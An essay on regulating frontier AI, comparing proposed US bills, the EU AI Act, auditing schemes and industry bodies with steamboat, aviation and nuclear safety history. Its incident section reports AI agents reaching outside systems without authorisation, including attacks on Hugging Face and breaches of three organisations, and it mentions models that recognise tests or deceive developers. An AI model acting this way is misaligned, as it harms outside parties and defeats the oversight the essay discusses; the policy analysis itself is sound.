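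A House bill that Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November would have the National Security Agency review AI models before their release. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, and a company could release its model if the government missed the deadline. Frances Kelsey also had 60 days at the FDA, but she could restart the 60 days if an application was incomplete. If the reviewers of AI models couldn't do that, a company with poor evidence might be able to release its model just by waiting for the deadline to pass.

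None of these proposals is law. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January, but WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* finds no clear consensus on what a federal law should contain. Trump has also resisted anything that might hold the industry back.

A federal law could also weaken oversight. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would override state AI laws. The Frontier Act, as introduced, would stop states from adding their own duties on audits and incident reports. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that one of the act's sponsors is rewriting it to let stricter state laws stand, possibly without her Republican co-author.

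### A standard to test against

The steamboat Act of 1838 required inspections but set no standard of soundness, and AI auditing could repeat that mistake. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that asks for independent external auditors but sets no standard for passing an audit. The newsletter Regroup Playbook points out that AI auditors want a globally recognised benchmark, which doesn't exist yet.

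European law has the same weakness, because it largely lets companies set their own limits on risk. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the large-scale risks that providers of the most advanced models must address, including chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control. The list does not specify how much risk is too much.

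The most detailed plan for auditing comes from Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want outside experts to check developers' safety claims using confidential information, and they describe four levels of assurance:

- At level 1, the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them.
- At level 2, they see more confidential information and examine the company as a whole. The paper recommends this soon for the leading developers.
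- At level 3, they take still less on trust.
- At level 4, they can rule out serious deception by the company.

Levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet. Even level 4 is about deception by the company, so auditors would still have to deal with models that recognise tests.

An audit can also go out of date within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models. Brundage and colleagues therefore want findings to lapse automatically once their assumptions no longer hold, and major changes to trigger a new review. Such a rule might have caught Boeing's late change to MCAS. They also propose a body to accredit auditors and remove bad ones. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and might gain from compulsory audits, though they also know how the work is done.

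Some people object that any standard written now would be premature. Amodei held a version of this view in 2023 and 2024, when nobody knew what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. He feared that a law would create pointless paperwork and miss the real dangers. He now thinks the risks are clear enough, mainly because of what Anthropic's Mythos Preview could do in cybersecurity. Clear risks are a good reason to want tests, but they don't show that the tests are ready.

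The steamboat case is somewhat reassuring, because the pressure test was sound even though the senators who recommended it were wrong about why boilers exploded. But a weak boiler couldn't recognise a test, whereas an AI model might, so a crude standard for AI might do harm by certifying models that have only learned to pass it. Some requirements avoid this problem. For example, Amodei also proposes strong protection of model weights, which inspectors could check with ordinary computer security methods.

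### The 2026 incidents as near misses

Several times in 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic reached external systems without authorisation. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, says some of these incidents caused damage, so calling them near misses would understate them. But they did far less harm than similar behaviour by more capable agents could do.

| Incident | When it happened | When the public learned of it |
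|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| Anthropic models breached three organisations | From April | 30 July |
| OpenAI agents probed US government websites | Summer | By 25 September |
| An OpenAI agent in training contacted an outside chatbot | 20 September | By 25 September |

Most of these dates come from OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack and from news reports by Anadolu Agency, the Associated Press and Press Trust of India. Disclosure was faster than in the nuclear industry in the 1970s, when the lesson of Davis-Besse still hadn't reached other plants after 18 months. But at least three months passed between Anthropic's first breach and its announcement.

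Hugging Face announced the July attack four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that companies had reported incidents to the Commission, as the AI Act requires, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. Companies can't report incidents they haven't noticed, so a duty to report has to come with a duty to monitor.

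On 26 August, about six weeks after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI and the research groups METR and Redwood published reports on it. That is fast for an accident investigation. But METR has no legal right to a company's records, whereas the NTSB can require an airline to hand over evidence.

Public bodies are mostly looking for violations. The Federal Trade Commission has confirmed an industry-wide investigation, and Virkkunen says several American states are investigating too. The European Commission's November questions are broader. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that the Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, which models caused them, which occurred in Europe and what the companies changed afterwards. In the House, a new group of members interested in AI safety plans to assess the causes of future incidents, but such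 groups cannot compel evidence.

People disagree about whether investigations of harm from AI should assign blame. The legal scholar Zephyr Teachout says in the *Los Angeles Times* that police and prosecutors don't stop investigating when someone says the harm was unintended, and shouldn't here. Hassan Shahidi, who heads the Flight Safety Foundation, recommends aviation's practice of finding the cause without assigning liability (*The Straits Times*, "AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety"). American aviation does both through separate bodies and keeps the NTSB's conclusions out of lawsuits, but AI so far has prosecutors and no equivalent of the NTSB.

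The incidents also exposed a gap in the law, because they happened during testing or training and most of the rules are about products:

- Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports lawyers' view that the AI Act's exemption for research puts testing out of its reach. The Commission is questioning the companies anyway.
- California requires a report on a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, though it separately covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer.
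- The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representative Ted Lieu introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed its role, would require reports within 15 days. But it excludes incidents in structured testing and systems that companies don't offer to others, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It might not have covered the attack that prompted it.

The Chernobyl reactor also exploded during a test, so it makes little sense to exempt tests of a system that can do damage outside the laboratory. The Frontier Act comes closer to covering such tests. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the act's emergency orders could restrict a model's development and internal use as well as its release.

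### When companies stop themselves

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. It dropped the promise in a new version of its safety policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Nine months later, Anthropic delayed training its latest model even though it had dropped the promise.

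OpenAI has stopped work several times. In August it paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and its *Path to Astra* says it held back its largest planned training run until the 28th. After the incident of 20 September it paused most other work in which its most capable models could use tools. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorisation in internal tests.

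These decisions were expensive and no regulator ordered them, so they are evidence against the view that competition makes restraint impossible. But OpenAI's pauses came after incidents that had embarrassed it, and OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to resume. Its September incident happened about three weeks after it restarted its largest training run. The Comet's airline also voluntarily grounded the planes after the first crash and put them back into service before anyone knew the cause.

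The public also hears mainly about pauses that companies announce, and outsiders cannot count the times staff asked for a pause and managers refused.

### Penalties

The EU can fine a company that breaks its rules on general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which a company of that size takes in about every ten minutes. Lieu's bill would allow fines of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

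No public body had announced a fine for any of the 2026 incidents by early December. The size of a fine may matter less than people think, since the managers at Peach Bottom gave in only when they needed permission to reopen the plant. If the same is true of AI companies, the EU's power to restrict a model is more important than its power to fine.

Lina Khan, former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, argues in a Los Angeles Times commentary that product liability and other long-standing laws already apply to AI. She is probably right, and regulators could use those laws without waiting for Congress. Crowell & Moring describe two bills that would make the operators and developers of AI agents liable for hacking, which suggests that several legislators think existing law is unclear. Either way, liability comes after the harm, and it did little to make steamboats safer.

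### An INPO for AI

David Victor argues in the Los Angeles Times that regulation has two jobs. The first is to learn about new risks and spread the lessons, which the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) does for nuclear plants, and the second is to impose binding rules and penalties. He wants the large American AI companies to set up a body similar to INPO, starting with as few members as possible and later adding companies from other countries. Victor sits on INPO's independent advisory board, so he knows it well but may be biased in its favor.

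The nearest thing to this so far is the embedded evaluator, an outsider with inside access to a company's work. Anthropic committed to accepting them in September 2026, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Regroup Playbook reports that leading companies have begun giving independent evaluators the same access as staff. Victor thinks the arrangement lacks the independence it needs. It is somewhat like the NRC's practice of basing inspectors at nuclear plants, but these evaluators don't have a regulator like the NRC backing them.

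The AI industry clearly meets one of the five conditions that seem to have helped INPO, a small number of firms. Those firms plausibly share a reputation, though Victor doubts that the incidents so far have frightened them enough to act. Expert inspectors exist, but companies won't want to lend engineers to rivals or let rivals see their trade secrets, so Victor would hire permanent staff and pay them well. The United States mostly lacks real penalties and a public regulator for AI. Victor says the biggest problem may be that the government can no longer credibly threaten to step in.

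Insurance discounts also gave INPO some of its influence, but insurers are still asking governments whether they may exclude AI risks from their policies.

Other proposals emphasise enforcement more. Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* borrows Rees's idea that companies are hostages of each other, and suggests that they evaluate one another's models before release, with the state as a background enforcer. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. FINRA may be a better model than INPO because it can fine its members and expel them from the business.

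The Live Science article concedes that an industry body could turn into a cartel or a publicity exercise. The cartel problem hardly arose for the utilities that founded INPO, because most were local monopolies. AI companies compete directly, so if they agreed to delay their models, they would be agreeing to offer customers less, and a government would have to decide when safety justified that.

### Singapore and the aviation model

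On 17 September 2026 Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, said that AI may eventually need a safety regime similar to the one for civil aviation. The Straits Times describes one possible version, in which an international body would agree on the rules and national regulators would make companies follow them. The international body would be modelled on the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets technical standards but doesn't enforce them.

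ICAO's history is encouraging. According to Regroup Playbook, more than 50 countries met in Chicago in late 1944 to write ICAO's founding convention. The United States wanted open competition between airlines, while Britain wanted an authority to share out routes and set fares. They never really settled the matter, but they did agree on weather reports, air traffic control and pilots' licences. The newsletter suggests that countries could likewise agree on AI safety standards and leave computer chips and export controls to other talks. At the United Nations General Assembly in September, Singapore proposed a framework convention on AI, and Singapore and Germany both proposed mandatory testing and incident reporting.

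The comparison with aviation is weak in two ways. First, Alan Tan, who teaches aviation law at the National University of Singapore, says that nobody disputes the need for rigorous aircraft safety, but that there is little agreement on how far to prioritise safety for AI. Second, a country can turn away an airliner, because the airliner has to land there to do business. But a model can reach users over the internet, and people can run copied weights without anyone's permission.

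The AI Act avoids part of this problem because it applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, including Chinese companies. The White House accord covers only the companies that signed it: Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The United States and China, whose companies build most of the leading models, have resisted calls for a slowdown. But they agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents, which could at least help each learn from the other's near misses.

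### Objections to binding rules

Critics of the industry complain that AI companies are writing the rules that will bind them. The Los Angeles Times commentary treats the White House accord as pure self-regulation. The accord asks for outside auditors, internal controls, an internal team to check products and a board committee, but never mentions government oversight. The commentary also questions OpenAI's plan to make a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology the main American overseer, because almost every AI company belongs to a consortium run by the institute. Amodei's plan is stricter, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* expected people to accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its own dominance.

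A rule can work even when industry helps write it. NHTSA took its first car standards from the industry, and boiler makers asked for a uniform code before engineers wrote one. Public bodies could then enforce and tighten those rules, but nobody can enforce the White House accord. The accord calls for external auditors, which the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme lacked at first, but when that programme added outside certification, the change had no detectable effect on accidents.

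Others worry about losing the benefits of AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for them. That sounds callous, but every regulator accepts some risk, and the deaths from coal smoke show that too much caution can kill people. Amodei shares the concern when it comes to medicines that AI may help discover, since new medicines now take seven or eight years to get through regulation. He wants stricter rules for AI models and faster approval for what they produce.

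Delay is also relatively expensive for AI developers. If a model stays competitive for six months, a 60-day review takes up a third of that time, whereas an airliner design can sell for decades. Shahidi replies that people adopt a technology more readily when they trust that someone is managing its risks. The history of aviation fits that claim, but cars sold well for decades while they were very dangerous.

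One way to limit the cost is to put the heaviest duties on the largest developers. Dennis Yap, who runs a Singaporean AI company, says a small radio-controlled plane shouldn't face the same rules as an A380. Lieu's bill takes this approach by covering only systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. But the bill would not cover a small company that published the weights of a dangerous model, whereas steamboat owners couldn't avoid inspection by running cheap boats.
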